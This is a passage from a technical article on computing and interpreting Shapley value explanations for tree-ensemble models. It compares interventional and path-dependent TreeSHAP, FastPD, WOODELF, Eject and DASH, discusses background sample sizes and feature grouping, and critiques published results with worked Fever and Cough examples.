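where $N_{\text{coal}}$ is the number of coalitions and $n$ the number of cases. The expected score equals the error of $\hat v$ plus a constant that is the same for every method, so a lower score means a better estimate of $v(S)$. But the constant is unknown, so the score can only rank methods and can't tell us how close the best one is to the truth.

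A better score also doesn't guarantee better Shapley values, because errors in different coalitions can cancel. Jullum and colleagues acknowledge this but consider the score a decent measure, since it rose roughly in line with the true error in simulations. In the Fever and Cough tree, it ranks two methods in the wrong order. For the two single-symptom coalitions, correct conditional values score 288, path-dependent TreeSHAP 544 and the marginal value function 800, so TreeSHAP appears to be the better approximation. But its Shapley values are off by 16 points for the 50% of patients who cough, while the marginal ones are off by 16 points only for the 10% who have just one of the two symptoms.

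*Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* uses this score to compare many estimators on real data. It also tests a newer option, TabPFN, a neural network pre-trained on more than 100 million synthetic datasets. TabPFN can make predictions for a new dataset without further training, so it can serve as the regression model for every coalition.

Two of the study's five datasets involve tree ensembles. In one, the wine data, the model is a random forest with 11 features. The independence method, which estimates marginal values, scored 0.145 (lower is better). The Gaussian, copula, conditional inference tree and VAEAC methods scored between 0.093 and 0.118. Separate regression did best, scoring 0.082 with CatBoost, a boosting library, and 0.071 with random forests.

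TabPFN's best score on the wine data was 0.129. The paper describes TabPFN as only slightly worse than the tree-based regressions for models like this one, but this score is closer to the independence method's. TabPFN did better on the Adult census data, where the model is a CatBoost ensemble with 14 features. It scored 0.029 there, not far behind the tree-based methods and well ahead of the independence method, which scored 0.041.

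These results support the study's advice to use a regression model of the same type as the model being explained. Tree ensembles produce step functions, which other trees can reproduce well. TabPFN performed best on the other three datasets, where the explained models were smooth.

In simulations with normally distributed features, the Gaussian and copula methods were the most accurate, as expected when their assumptions are true. Both became notably less accurate when the features followed a skewed distribution. An analyst who doesn't know the distribution therefore has reason to try several estimators and compare their scores.

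The table below summarizes the options. Times are for 250 cases from the wine data and, in the last two rows, 162 cases from the Adult data. They are only roughly comparable because TabPFN ran on a GPU and the other methods ran on CPUs.

| Method | Main assumption | Data needed | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete | features vary little within a bin | matching rows for every coalition | grows with the number of coalitions |
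| Leaf | leaves are narrow in all relevant directions | training rows | up to $2^D$ coalitions per leaf; about a minute for 1,000 Adult cases |
| Surrogate tree | a shallow tree can imitate the model | training rows and predictions | about eight models per split, plus all selected coalitions |
| Gaussian | joint normal distribution | enough rows to estimate covariances | wine: 4 hours |
| Copula | normal dependence after rescaling | enough rows to estimate covariances | wine: 5 hours |
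| Empirical | rows close on known features have similar unknown ones | many rows near each case | distances to all rows for each coalition |
| Conditional inference trees | rows in the same group are interchangeable | enough rows in each group | $2^M-2$ trees |
| VAEAC | one network can learn all conditional distributions | enough rows to train the network | wine: 6 hours |
| Separate tree-based regression | the regressions are flexible enough | training rows and predictions | wine: 2 to 9 hours; Adult: 35 days |
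| TabPFN, separate regression | pre-training suits the data | up to 50,000 rows by default | wine: 8 to 29 minutes; Adult: 11 hours to 3 days |

The 35 days are for a dataset with only 14 features, which has 16,384 coalitions. The mortgage data that Aas and her co-authors used have 28 features, and so about 268 million coalitions. Treating each of the twelve groups of related features as a single player reduces this to 4,096, but gives only one attribution per group. Without grouping, an analyst has to sample coalitions or use a method that shares one model among all of them. With TabPFN, sharing a model through surrogate regression was less accurate than separate regression on all five datasets.

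## Does switching to marginal Shapley values solve the problem?

Conditional Shapley values can take days to compute, largely because each coalition requires its own conditional distribution. Marginal Shapley values don't require these distributions, and interventional TreeSHAP estimates them from a background sample. For users who want marginal values, this method replaces a bias that persists even with more data with a random error that shrinks as the sample grows, but it doesn't help users who want conditional values.

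### One patient and one background row

The algorithm compares the patient with one background row $z$ at a time. For each coalition, it imagines a hybrid that has the patient's values for the known features and the row's values for the unknown ones. The value function is the model's output for this hybrid:

$$v_z(S) = f(x_S, z_{\text{rest}})$$

Running the model on every hybrid would take $2^M$ evaluations. The algorithm instead goes through the leaves and works out which coalitions lead to each one. Lundberg and colleagues published it without a proof, which *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* later supplied. At each test on the path to a leaf, there are four possibilities:

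- If the patient and the row both pass, every hybrid passes.
- If both fail, no hybrid can reach the leaf, so it contributes nothing.
- If only the patient passes, a hybrid passes only when the feature is known.
- If only the row passes, a hybrid passes only when the feature is unknown.

Coalition membership therefore matters only where the patient and the row take different branches. Let $K$ be the set of features that must be known to reach the leaf, and $U$ the set that must be unknown. If a feature belongs to both sets, no hybrid reaches the leaf. For example, a path may require a temperature above 38 degrees and then at most 39. If the patient's temperature is 39.5 and the row's is 37, neither value passes both tests.

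Otherwise, a hybrid reaches the leaf exactly when its coalition contains all of $K$ and none of $U$. With $k$ features in $K$ and $u$ in $U$, a leaf with value $c$ contributes

$$\phi_i = \begin{cases} c\,\dfrac{(k-1)!\,u!}{(k+u)!} & \text{if } i \in K \\[2ex] -c\,\dfrac{k!\,(u-1)!}{(k+u)!} & \text{if } i \in U \\[1ex] 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The first fraction is the share of orders in which feature $i$ becomes known after the rest of $K$ and before all of $U$, so that learning $i$ makes the leaf reachable. The second is the share in which $i$ becomes known after all of $K$ and before the rest of $U$, so that learning $i$ makes the leaf unreachable. The algorithm can store these fractions in advance, so each leaf requires almost no computation.

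In Model B, for example, the tree predicts 90 for patients with both symptoms, 10 for those with Cough alone and 0 for everyone else. Suppose the patient has both symptoms and the background row has neither. The tree reaches the leaf with value 90 only when both features are known, so each gets 90 × 1/2 = 45 points. It reaches the leaf with value 10 only when Cough is known and Fever is unknown, so Cough gets 5 points and Fever loses 5. The totals, 40 for Fever and 50 for Cough, add up to 90, the difference between the patient's prediction and the row's.

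### Averaging over the rows

The algorithm repeats this for every background row and averages the results. Take again the tree that predicts 80 for patients with both symptoms and 0 for everyone else, with symptoms that agree with probability 0.9. If all 400 patients serve as the background sample, a patient with both symptoms gets:

| Background row | Number of rows | Fever | Cough |
|---|---|---|---|
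| Both symptoms | 180 | 0 | 0 |
| Fever only | 20 | 0 | 80 |
| Cough only | 20 | 80 | 0 |
| Neither | 180 | 40 | 40 |
| Average | | 22 | 22 |

These are the correct marginal values, whereas path-dependent TreeSHAP returned 38 and 6. Because Shapley values are linear, averaging them over the rows gives the Shapley values of the averaged value function,

$$\hat v(S) = \frac{1}{n_b} \sum_{j=1}^{n_b} f(x_S, z^{(j)}_{\text{rest}})$$

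where $n_b$ is the number of background rows. This is an ordinary sample mean, so it converges to $\mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{\text{rest}})]$, the marginal value function, as the sample grows.

The formula uses only the model's outputs, not its covers or the order of its tests. Two trees that compute the same function therefore get identical values from the same background sample, as implementation invariance requires.

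The values depend on who is in the background sample. If it contains only the 200 patients with Fever, the same patient gets 0 points for Fever and 8 for Cough. This is correct for the new comparison, because having a fever does not distinguish the patient from that group. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* describes these values as answers to contrastive questions, such as why a model gives one person a higher risk of stroke than another. A lender could compare a rejected applicant with all applicants or only with successful ones, and the two comparisons might give different main reasons for the rejection. An explanation is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the background sample.

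### How many background rows are enough?

In the table above, Fever's value varies from row to row with a standard deviation of about 24 points. The average has a standard error of 2.4 points with 100 randomly drawn rows and 0.7 with 1,000. An average over 100 rows is far more accurate here than path-dependent TreeSHAP, which is off by 16 points, but 100 rows are too few to rank features whose true values differ by only a point or two.

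Using more background rows takes more time because the algorithm compares every case with every background row in every tree. Explaining 8,000 cases with 8,000 background rows requires 64 million comparisons per tree. SHAP's documentation for `TreeExplainer` recommends 100 to 1,000 random rows.

Users who follow this advice may find that SHAP uses fewer rows than they supplied. Its `Independent` masker, which fills in unknown features, uses at most 100 rows by default and subsamples any larger dataset. Liu and colleagues report the same limit for interventional TreeSHAP, as do Nadel and Wettenstein, who write that the library uses the first 100 rows. If that were so, a dataset sorted by date or outcome could give a badly skewed sample.

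Version 0.52.0 of the library, released on May 28, 2026, still subsamples the background data. SHAP's *Release notes* (2026) for that version announce a log message that appears when this happens, but Python hides "INFO" messages by default, so many users will not see it. Users can raise the default limit of 100 with the masker's `max_samples` setting. Before relying on a close ranking, it helps to check how many rows the explainer holds.

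The number of rows needed depends on the model. In the tests on 96 public datasets, 100 rows were usually enough, but not always. Liu and colleagues suggest computing the results with 100 rows and again with a larger sample, such as 200. If the results differ noticeably, 100 rows are too few.

### Counting the rows only once

Interventional TreeSHAP repeats much of its work for each case it explains. A background row affects a leaf's contribution only through the tests it passes on the path to that leaf, and these don't depend on the case being explained. Newer algorithms process the background rows once and reuse the results, so their running time grows with the sum of the numbers of cases and rows rather than their product.

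Zern, Broelemann and Kasneci (2023) introduced such a method in *Interventional SHAP Values and Interaction Values for Piecewise Linear Regression Trees*. It passes all background rows through the tree together and computes only the differences $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$, since Shapley values depend only on these differences. For a tree of depth $D$ and $n_e$ cases to explain, Liu and colleagues report a running time on the order of $2^D n_b + 3^D D\, n_e$, compared with $D\,2^D n_e n_b$ for interventional TreeSHAP.

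Liu and colleagues designed FastPD to compute $v(S)$ itself, so that analysts can also examine the separate effects and interactions that a Shapley value combines. It rewrites the sample mean as a sum over leaves:

$$\hat v(S) = \sum_{\ell} c_\ell\; \mathbb{1}[x \text{ satisfies the conditions of } \ell \text{ on } S]\; \frac{N_{-S}(\ell)}{n_b}$$

Here $N_{-S}(\ell)$ is the number of background rows that satisfy the leaf's conditions on the unknown features. The algorithm has two phases:

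1. In the counting phase, it sends the background rows down the tree. For every leaf and every set of features on its path, it lists the rows that would reach the leaf if the tree ignored the tests on those features.
2. In the evaluation phase, it takes a case and a coalition, follows the case at tests on known features and takes both branches at the others. At each leaf it reaches, it looks up the matching count.

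In the Fever and Cough tree, the leaf with value 80 receives 180 patients normally, 200 if the tree ignores the Fever test, 200 if it ignores the Cough test and 400 if it ignores both. When only Fever is known, FastPD uses the 200 patients who cough and returns 80 × 200/400 = 40, the correct marginal value. Those 200 include 20 who cough without a fever. The stored covers do not show these 20 separately, so FastPD needs the data itself.

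FastPD's running time is at most on the order of $2^{D+F}(n_e + n_b)$, where $F$ is the number of different features the tree tests. The exponential factor is manageable for shallow trees but not for deep ones. Memory also limits the depth. A leaf whose path tests six different features requires 64 lists, so a full tree of depth 6 can require about 4,000 lists, and one of depth 12 about 17 million. After the counting phase, the algorithm can save memory by keeping only the length of each list.

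Liu and colleagues prove that for a bounded model, FastPD's estimate of $v(S)$ converges to the marginal value function as the background sample grows. This follows from the law of large numbers, because FastPD computes the sample mean exactly. They also prove a stronger result for analysts who want to learn about the world and not just the model. If the model converges uniformly to the true relationship as its training data grow, FastPD's estimates converge to the marginal function of that relationship.

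To compare running times, they trained an XGBoost model with 20 trees of depth 5 on seven features and used the same rows as cases and as background. They modified the SHAP library to accept more than 100 background rows. The average times over 100 runs were:

| Method | 1,000 cases and rows | 8,000 cases and rows |
|---|---|---|
| Running the model on every hybrid | 217 s | 13,722 s |
| Interventional TreeSHAP | 4.86 s | 295 s |
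| Zern and colleagues | 0.16–0.18 s | 1.26 s |
| FastPD | 0.16–0.18 s | 1.26 s |
| Path-dependent TreeSHAP | 0.016 s | 0.09 s |

With eight times as many cases and rows, the first two methods take about 60 times as long, while FastPD takes seven or eight times as long. At 8,000 rows, FastPD is more than 200 times as fast as interventional TreeSHAP. It is 14 times slower than path-dependent TreeSHAP, but the difference is only about a second.

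### Very large datasets and deep trees

The WOODELF algorithm of Nadel and Wettenstein also counts the rows once. It uses these counts to compute every feature's contribution for every pattern of passed and failed tests that a case could have, so explaining a case only requires looking up its pattern at each leaf.

Nadel and Wettenstein tested WOODELF on a network-intrusion dataset with about 3 million cases, 4.9 million background rows and 127 features, using an XGBoost model with 100 trees of depth 6. It computed all marginal Shapley values in 162 seconds on a CPU and 16 seconds on a GPU. The method of Zern and colleagues took 44 minutes. Nadel and Wettenstein estimate that the SHAP library's interventional algorithm would have taken eight years.

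Path-dependent TreeSHAP is popular largely because it is fast, but these results weaken the case for choosing it for speed. On the same data, the SHAP library took 51 minutes to compute path-dependent values, about 19 times as long as WOODELF took to compute marginal ones. When WOODELF computed both kinds on a CPU, the path-dependent values took 96 seconds, so using the correct marginal weights took about a minute longer for this dataset. Newer path-dependent code is faster than the SHAP library was in this test, but few users would notice a difference of seconds.

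WOODELF's preparation step grows with $3^D$, so it loses its advantage when trees are very deep or datasets are small. *WOODELF-HD* (2026) is a version for deeper trees. Users of shapiq can install WOODELF as an optional package for large datasets.

### Symmetric trees

For symmetric trees, which CatBoost builds, the stored covers are enough to compute marginal Shapley values without a background sample. All nodes at the same depth of a symmetric tree apply the same test, so each combination of test outcomes has its own leaf, and the leaf's cover shows how often that combination occurred in training.

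A symmetric version of the Fever and Cough tree tests for Cough whether or not the patient has Fever. Its four leaves have covers of 180, 20, 20 and 180. The two leaves for patients who cough have a combined cover of 200 out of 400, which is the share needed to compute the marginal value of knowing Fever. Path-dependent TreeSHAP uses the same four covers but still returns 38 and 6, because it multiplies ratios along each path and never adds covers from different branches. For these trees, the bias comes entirely from how the algorithm uses the counts, not from missing information.

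*On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* turns this idea into an algorithm. In a symmetric tree, all cases in the same leaf have the same marginal Shapley values, so the algorithm computes them once per leaf and saves them in a table. To explain a case, it finds the case's leaf in each tree and adds up the saved values. The counts come from the whole training set, which is usually much larger than a background sample, so the random error is smaller.

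Building the tables takes most of the computation, on the order of $6^D D$ steps per tree. That is about 280,000 steps at depth 6 and 600 million at depth 10, and CatBoost's documentation recommends depths in this range. Once the tables exist, each explanation takes only about $D$ steps per tree.

The paper notes that any decision tree can be converted into a symmetric one that computes the same function, but the original covers may not be enough to calculate those of the new leaves. For example, converting the three-leaf Fever and Cough tree would split the 200 patients without Fever by whether they cough, and the original tree doesn't contain those counts. The method therefore generally still needs a background sample for XGBoost and LightGBM models.

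### Stopping at the first unknown feature

*Exact Shapley Values for Local and Model-True Explanations of Decision Tree Ensembles* (Campbell, Roder and colleagues, 2021) introduced a different method, Eject, which doesn't average over hybrids at all. Eject first gives every internal node a value, the same way training gives values to leaves. To find $v(S)$, it follows the patient's path until it meets a test on an unknown feature, then returns that node's value.

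Campbell and colleagues object to both versions of TreeSHAP because both can credit a feature that the tree did not test for the case being explained. For example, if a patient coughs but has no fever, a tree that tests for Fever first predicts 0 without checking for Cough, yet both versions give Cough 2 points. The credit comes from the coalitions in which Fever is unknown, since Cough would matter if the patient had a fever. Eject gives Cough 0 and needs to consider only the features on the patient's path, which keeps the number of coalitions small in shallow trees.

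But Eject depends even more on the tree's structure than path-dependent TreeSHAP does. With Fever at the root, the nodes on the path of a patient with both symptoms have values of 36, 72 and 80. If only Cough is known, Eject stops at the root and returns 36. The attributions are

$$\phi_{\text{Fever}} = \tfrac12[(72-36)+(80-36)] = 40, \qquad \phi_{\text{Cough}} = \tfrac12[(36-36)+(80-72)] = 4$$

and they switch places if the tree tests for Cough first. Independence doesn't solve the problem either. If the symptoms are independent, Eject gives 40 and 20 points, while path-dependent TreeSHAP correctly gives 30 each. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* also gives a counterexample in which Eject violates implementation invariance.

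The property that motivates Eject has the same weakness, because whether a tree tests a feature for a particular patient depends on how its tests are arranged. If the tree tests for Cough first, the path of the patient without Fever includes Cough, even though the prediction is the same. Eject may suit someone who wants to trace a specific tree's calculation, but it does not estimate marginal or conditional Shapley values.

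The 96-dataset comparison is the more informative test of whether switching makes a difference, because it measures path-based weights directly against marginal ones. It showed large differences in a third of the datasets. Campbell and colleagues found that path-dependent and interventional TreeSHAP gave nearly identical results on simulated, breast-cancer and mortality data, but they were comparing the gap between the two versions with the much larger gap between TreeSHAP and Eject.

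### What marginal values leave out

Switching to marginal values removes the partial conditioning in path-dependent TreeSHAP but doesn't replace it with correct conditioning. For the model that ignores Fever, interventional TreeSHAP gives Fever 0 points, no matter how large the background sample is. An analyst who wants to know how much Fever reveals about the prediction needs the conditional value, which is 16 points. In the earlier simulation where the model used ten features, marginal values were also slightly further from the conditional benchmark than path-dependent values at a correlation of 0.9.

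Marginal values still depend on hybrids that may never occur, such as a child with a driving licence. A tree returns a number even for these, because its leaves cover the whole input space. If it makes no further tests for people with a licence, it gives the child the average outcome of licensed adults. Using more background rows does not help, because it only makes the average over such hybrids more precise.

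One reply is that the model's behavior on such inputs is part of the model. Liu and colleagues accept this when the purpose is to understand a trained model, and note that its behavior outside the training data can be of interest. For example, a developer may want to know what will happen if the customer base changes or a data feed fails. For this purpose, an odd output for an unusual hybrid is a useful finding about the model rather than an error in the explanation.

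The reply is weaker when the explanation is for someone affected by the decision. A rejected applicant learns little from the model's score for an impossible combination of income and debt, even if the software would return that score.

Switching to marginal Shapley values doesn't solve the problem when the purpose is to learn about the world. If some combinations of feature values never occur, we can't learn their outcomes from the data. Liu and colleagues point out that we then can't determine the true marginal function without further assumptions, such as a particular mathematical form for the relationship. In their simulations, FastPD accurately recovered a feature's effect in the fitted XGBoost model, but that effect differed from the true one, and the gap widened as the correlation rose from 0.3 to 0.7.

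For such purposes, they suggest considering average local effects, which measure how the output responds to small changes around real cases and so avoid hybrids far from the data. These averages describe a feature's effect across a population, so they cannot explain a single prediction.

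## What distortion remains after the explanation method is corrected?

An exact explanation shows how one fitted model uses its features. If two features carry nearly the same signal, the model may use one rather than the other by chance, and a more accurate explanation method can't change which one it uses.

Suppose that patients with both Fever and Cough have an average recorded risk of about 89, that everyone else has a risk of 0, and that the symptoms agree with probability 0.9. A learner that may make only one split can use either symptom. Each tree predicts 80 for patients with the chosen symptom and 0 for the rest, and the two fit equally well, so a few patients in the training sample decide which one we get. For a patient with both symptoms, the exact Shapley values are:

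| | Fever, marginal | Cough, marginal | Fever, conditional | Cough, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree that splits on Fever | 40 | 0 | 24 | 16 |
| Tree that splits on Cough | 0 | 40 | 16 | 24 |

The marginal values are correct for both trees, since each tree uses only one symptom. If a refit moves 40 points from Fever to Cough, the explanation has changed because the model has changed. Conditional values reduce the shift to 8 points because they also credit the unused symptom for the information it carries, but the symptoms' ranking still reverses.

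We can separate the two problems by changing the explanation method and the model one at a time. Explaining the same model with two methods shows how the methods differ. To see the effect of arbitrary choices in training, we can refit the model and keep the method fixed.

### Why an early choice might compound

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, argue that gradient boosting amplifies an arbitrary early choice of feature, because each tree fits the errors left by earlier trees. Once a tree has split on one of two correlated features, that feature has a slight advantage in fitting the remaining errors, and the advantage builds up over many trees. They call the result first-mover bias.

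Their algebraic illustration doesn't establish this. It takes two features $A$ and $B$ with variance 1 and correlation $\rho$, and an outcome $y = A + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is noise. Each boosting step regresses the current errors on one feature and adds a fraction $\eta$ of the fitted effect to the model. After a first step on $A$, the gains available from the two features are

$$\text{gain}(A) = (1-\eta)^2, \qquad \text{gain}(B) = \rho^2(1-\eta)^2$$

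so $A$ leads by a factor of $1/\rho^2$, or 1.23 at a correlation of 0.9. But $A$ led by the same factor before the first step, because the outcome depends only on $A$. The learner's preference for $A$ is correct, and the first step didn't strengthen it.

The relevant case is an outcome that depends on both features equally, such as $y = (A+B)/2$. After a first step on $A$, the covariances of the remaining errors with the features are

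$$\text{with } A:\ \tfrac{1+\rho}{2}(1-\eta), \qquad \text{with } B:\ \tfrac{1+\rho}{2}(1-\eta\rho)$$

The second is larger, so the next step picks $B$. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge that linear boosting alternates between the features in this case. They attribute the compounding in real boosted trees to threshold splits, deeper trees and the random selection of features for each tree. The argument for first-mover bias therefore depends on experiments.

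A companion paper measures the imbalance directly. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, trained XGBoost models with 100 trees on ten features in two correlated groups of five. They compared how often each model split on its first-mover, the feature at the root of the first tree, and on the other features in the same group. Their theory predicts a ratio of $1/(1-\rho^2)$:

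| | Correlation 0.3 | Correlation 0.7 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth 1 | 1.28 | 1.42 | 1.99 |
| Depth 3 | 1.19 | 1.24 | 1.30 |
| Depth 6 | 1.65 | 1.74 | 1.90 |
| Depth 10 | 2.23 | 2.28 | 2.49 |
| Theory | 1.10 | 1.96 | 5.26 |

The imbalance exists, but the formula greatly overestimates it at high correlations. With tree depths of 6 and 10, most of the imbalance is already present at a correlation of 0.3, so stronger dependence adds little.

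### What happens with more trees

For their main experiments, Caraker and colleagues simulated 5,000 rows with 50 features in ten groups of five. The outcome was a weighted sum of the group averages, so features in the same group mattered equally. In the most direct test, they set the correlation within groups to 0.9 and varied only the number of trees. They measured the share of a group's importance assigned to its top feature, which would be 20% if all five features were treated equally. Over 50 repetitions, this share grew steadily with the number of trees in a single boosted model, but stayed flat when they averaged the attributions of independently trained models with the same total number of trees. The paper shows the size of the effect only in a graph.

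A second comparison covers four approaches. The first is the usual workflow of tuning 30 models and explaining the best one. The second is a single model with about 15,000 trees. The third averages the SHAP values of 30 models that differ only in their random seeds. The fourth, DASH, trains 200 models with varied settings, discards the less accurate ones, and averages the SHAP values of about a dozen that use the features differently from one another.

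In the table, agreement is the average rank correlation between the feature rankings from repeated runs. Spread is the standard deviation of importance within a group, divided by the group's mean.

| | Agreement, correlation 0 | Agreement, correlation 0.9 | Spread, correlation 0 | Spread, correlation 0.9 | Prediction error, correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 30 models | 0.972 | 0.958 | 0.163 | 0.232 | 0.613 |
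| One model, 15,000 trees | 0.955 | 0.938 | 0.170 | 0.258 | 0.733 |
| Average of 30 seeds | 0.975 | 0.978 | 0.169 | 0.180 | 0.576 |
| DASH | 0.973 | 0.977 | 0.153 | 0.175 | 0.591 |

The pattern fits the theory, since correlation makes the single models less stable but hardly affects the averages. But the large model is a poor test of the theory. Its prediction error is much higher, so some of its instability may come from overfitting. Its agreement is also 0.018 below DASH's when the features are uncorrelated, almost half of the 0.039 gap at a correlation of 0.9. The "matched" tree count includes all 200 models that DASH trains, although DASH explains only about a dozen of them, with roughly 75 trees each.

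The agreement score is also insensitive to the problem it is supposed to measure. A method that ranked the ten groups perfectly but randomly shuffled the five features within each group would still score about 0.99. The spread is more informative. Its increase from 0.16 to 0.23 for the usual workflow is real but moderate.

Another experiment separated the sources of variation more cleanly by combining seven simulated datasets with seven training seeds at a correlation of 0.9. In the usual workflow, the training seed accounted for 41% of the variation in importance and the dataset for 38%. DASH reduced the variation due to the seed by 86%.

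The effect can be much larger in real data. The Wisconsin breast cancer data have 30 features, with 21 pairs correlated above 0.9. Caraker and colleagues kept the data fixed and repeated only the training. Agreement between runs was 0.376 for the usual workflow, 0.862 for the average over seeds and 0.925 for DASH. On the California housing data, where the correlations are milder, agreement was 0.969 for the usual workflow and 0.978 for DASH.

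### Training or explanation?

All of these experiments used interventional TreeSHAP with 100 background rows, so the faulty weights of the path-dependent version cannot have caused the instability. But 100 rows still leave some random error in the marginal values. If each model's explanation used a fresh background sample, averaging over models would reduce that error too. Repeating the comparison with a much larger background sample would show how much this error contributes to the instability.

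The companion paper compares two TreeSHAP variants, which it calls "marginal" and "interventional". The first is presumably path-dependent TreeSHAP, since the interventional variant is the one that estimates marginal values. When two features had equal effects, two refits ranked them in opposite orders about half the time under either variant, so switching variants does not remove the instability. A rate of about 50% is expected, however, because two equally important features have no correct order, whether or not they are correlated.

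The paper's results conflict for features with unequal effects. At a correlation of 0.9, with coefficients that differ by 0.2, the reversal rate is 48% in one table and 0% in another. Caraker and colleagues also conclude that conditional Shapley values do not solve the problem for features with equal effects. Their experiments don't test this, because neither variant computes conditional values, but the opening example shows that conditional rankings can reverse.

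### Averaging over independent fits

If chance decides which feature each model relies on more, averaging the explanations of independently trained models should cancel out these differences. In the opening example, averaging the two trees' marginal values gives each symptom 20 points.

Averaging over models makes the order of correlated features more stable only if the models are fitted separately. In another simulation with a correlation of 0.9, Caraker and colleagues found that the order of two features in the same group differed between runs 18.7% of the time for a single model. Repeatedly resampling the cases used to explain that model barely changed the rate (18.8%), while averaging over 25 models reduced it to 3.7%.

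The number of models needed depends on how close the features are. Let $\Delta$ be the average difference in importance between two features across refits, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of that difference. To get their order right 95% of the time, we need about

$$M \ge 2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

models. In the breast cancer data, $\Delta/\sigma$ is about 0.15 for one pair of perimeter and area measurements, which requires about 120 models. For features that are exactly equal, no number is enough, and the honest result is a tie. Caraker and colleagues prove the general version: no ranking can match every fitted model, stay the same across refits and put every pair in order. If one refit ranks income above debt and another does the opposite, a fixed ranking must contradict one of them or leave the pair tied.

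Averaging takes more computing time. In the simulations, DASH took 3.2 times as long as the usual workflow, and the average over 30 seeds took 5.4 times as long. The simpler 30-seed average was as stable as DASH on the linear data, but DASH did better on breast cancer data and on simulated data with curved effects and interactions.

A more serious problem is that the average no longer describes the model in use. Suppose a hospital uses the tree that splits on Cough. A patient who coughs but has no fever gets a prediction of 80, entirely because of the cough. The average of the two trees would predict 40 for this patient and give Fever −20 points, although the hospital's tree never uses Fever. Caraker and colleagues accept this mismatch and present DASH as an audit of the deployed model's rankings. Another solution is to deploy the averaged model. Because Shapley values are linear, the averaged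 attributions are exactly that model's marginal Shapley values if all the explanations use the same background rows.

Averaging can also understate real differences in importance between features. In one simulation, only the first of two features affected the outcome, and the second had a correlation of 0.9 with the first. The second feature should have received no importance, but it got 6.8% under the usual workflow, 7.4% with averaging over seeds and 8.9% with DASH. At a correlation of 0.95, DASH gave it 17.3%. DASH restricts the features available to each tree, so some trees must use the second feature as a substitute for the first.

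### Treating related features as a group

Grouping avoids the choice between related features by counting them as a single player. For a group $C$, the joint Shapley value is

$$\phi_C = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus C} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|C|-|S|)!}{(M-|C|+1)!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup C) - v(S)\bigr]$$

where $M$ is again the number of features. This is the ordinary Shapley formula with the whole group becoming known at once. In the opening example, the pair gets 40 points from either tree when the patient has both symptoms. If the patient has only a cough, the pair gets 40 points from one tree and −40 from the other, because the predictions themselves are 80 and 0. Grouping removes arbitrary divisions of credit, but not arbitrary differences in predictions.

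*On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* also mentions Owen values, which keep an attribution for each feature. They average only over orders in which the members of a group become known consecutively, so a group's attributions add up to its joint value. But with marginal values, the tree that splits on Cough still gives Cough all 40 points, so the arbitrary choice made in training affects the individual attributions, though not the group's total.

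A group's joint value can hide large effects that cancel. Suppose a model adds 30 points for Fever and subtracts 30 for Cough, and half of all patients have each symptom. For a patient with both, the marginal values are +15 and −15, so the group gets 0. The group looks irrelevant, although changing the Fever entry alone would change the prediction by 30 points. Similarly, if an auditor groups sex with occupation, the joint value can't show which of them the model uses. The result also depends on how the analyst groups the features, which is hard to decide when one feature is related to a second and the second to a third, but the first and third are nearly unrelated.

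Columns need to be grouped when several of them encode a single feature, as in the earlier example that stored Cough in two columns. One-hot encoding also splits a categorical feature, such as region, into one yes-or-no column per category. Amoukou and colleagues prove that the Shapley value of region is the joint value of its columns. Many analysts instead add up the columns' separate values, which generally gives a different result because those values include coalitions in which only some of the region columns are known.

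Amoukou and colleagues illustrated the error with a linear model that had one three-way category and three continuous features. The summed value often had the opposite sign from the category's true value. Their result concerns conditional values, but separate columns can also distort marginal ones. A hybrid can take one column from the patient and another from a background row, so it can belong to two regions at once or to none.

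### Practical checks

No single check covers all of these problems:

| Check | Can detect | Cannot detect |
|---|---|---|
| Run both TreeSHAP variants on one model | effects of the path-dependent weights | arbitrary choices in training |
| Refit with new seeds | choices that depend on the seed | accidents of the training sample |
| Refit on resampled rows | choices that depend on a few rows | errors that recur in every fit |
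| Enlarge the background sample | random error in marginal values | a background drawn from the wrong population |
| Report the value function | studies that measured different quantities | errors in computing the stated quantity |

When the two variants disagree, the cause may be a mismatch in the setup. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends first confirming that both methods explain the same output and define features the same way, then comparing value functions and background data, and then measuring each method's approximation error. If the variants still disagree and the background sample is large enough, the interventional values are appropriate for the marginal target. Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, because both variants return the same values for the two single-split trees above, and comparing them would not reveal that the symptom had been picked by chance.

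Refitting with new seeds works only if something in the training is random, which may not be the case with XGBoost's default settings. With random training, a simple test statistic for two features is

$$Z = \frac{\bar d}{s/\sqrt{M}}$$

where $\bar d$ is the average difference in their importance over $M$ refits and $s$ is its standard deviation. Caraker and colleagues suggest starting with five refits and treating the order as unstable if $Z$ is between −1.96 and 1.96. With only five refits, the usual 5% threshold is 2.78, not 1.96. A small $Z$ may also mean only that there were too few refits to tell.

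Caraker and colleagues also propose an index that divides the variation in a feature's SHAP values across models by its importance. In their simulations, the index had a rank correlation of −0.995 with true importance even when the features were independent. A high score therefore mainly indicates that a feature is unimportant, and is not good evidence of dependence.

Stable rankings can still be wrong. For example, Loecher (2023), in *Debiasing SHAP scores in random forests*, showed that uninformative features with many categories get inflated SHAP importance even when all features are independent. This separate problem arises because such features give the learner more chances to fit noise.

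An alternative to refitting that takes less computation is to keep the trees and vary only their leaf values. Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models*, add a few imaginary cases with unknown outcomes to the leaves and calculate the range of possible Shapley values. They compared the widths of these ranges with the variation over 100 refits on resampled rows. Across four datasets, the rank correlation was 0.80 to 0.92 for random forests but only 0.36 to 0.57 for single trees. The method can't detect that a refit might split on a different feature, because a feature that the trees never test always gets a range of exactly zero. In the opening example, the tree that splits on Cough would give Fever a value of 0 with no uncertainty, although a refit could give it 40.

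*Local Additive Feature Attribution* proposes a ten-item reporting checklist that includes the value function, the background data, the grouping of features and any random seeds. Its worked example explains a credit-risk model using interventional TreeSHAP with 1,000 background rows. The example reports "no sampling error", which is true only if those rows are the whole population of interest. It also discloses a correlation of 0.71 between income and debt-to-income ratio. But the checklist doesn't include refitting the model, so a lender could complete it without finding out that refitting with a new seed reverses the order of those two features.
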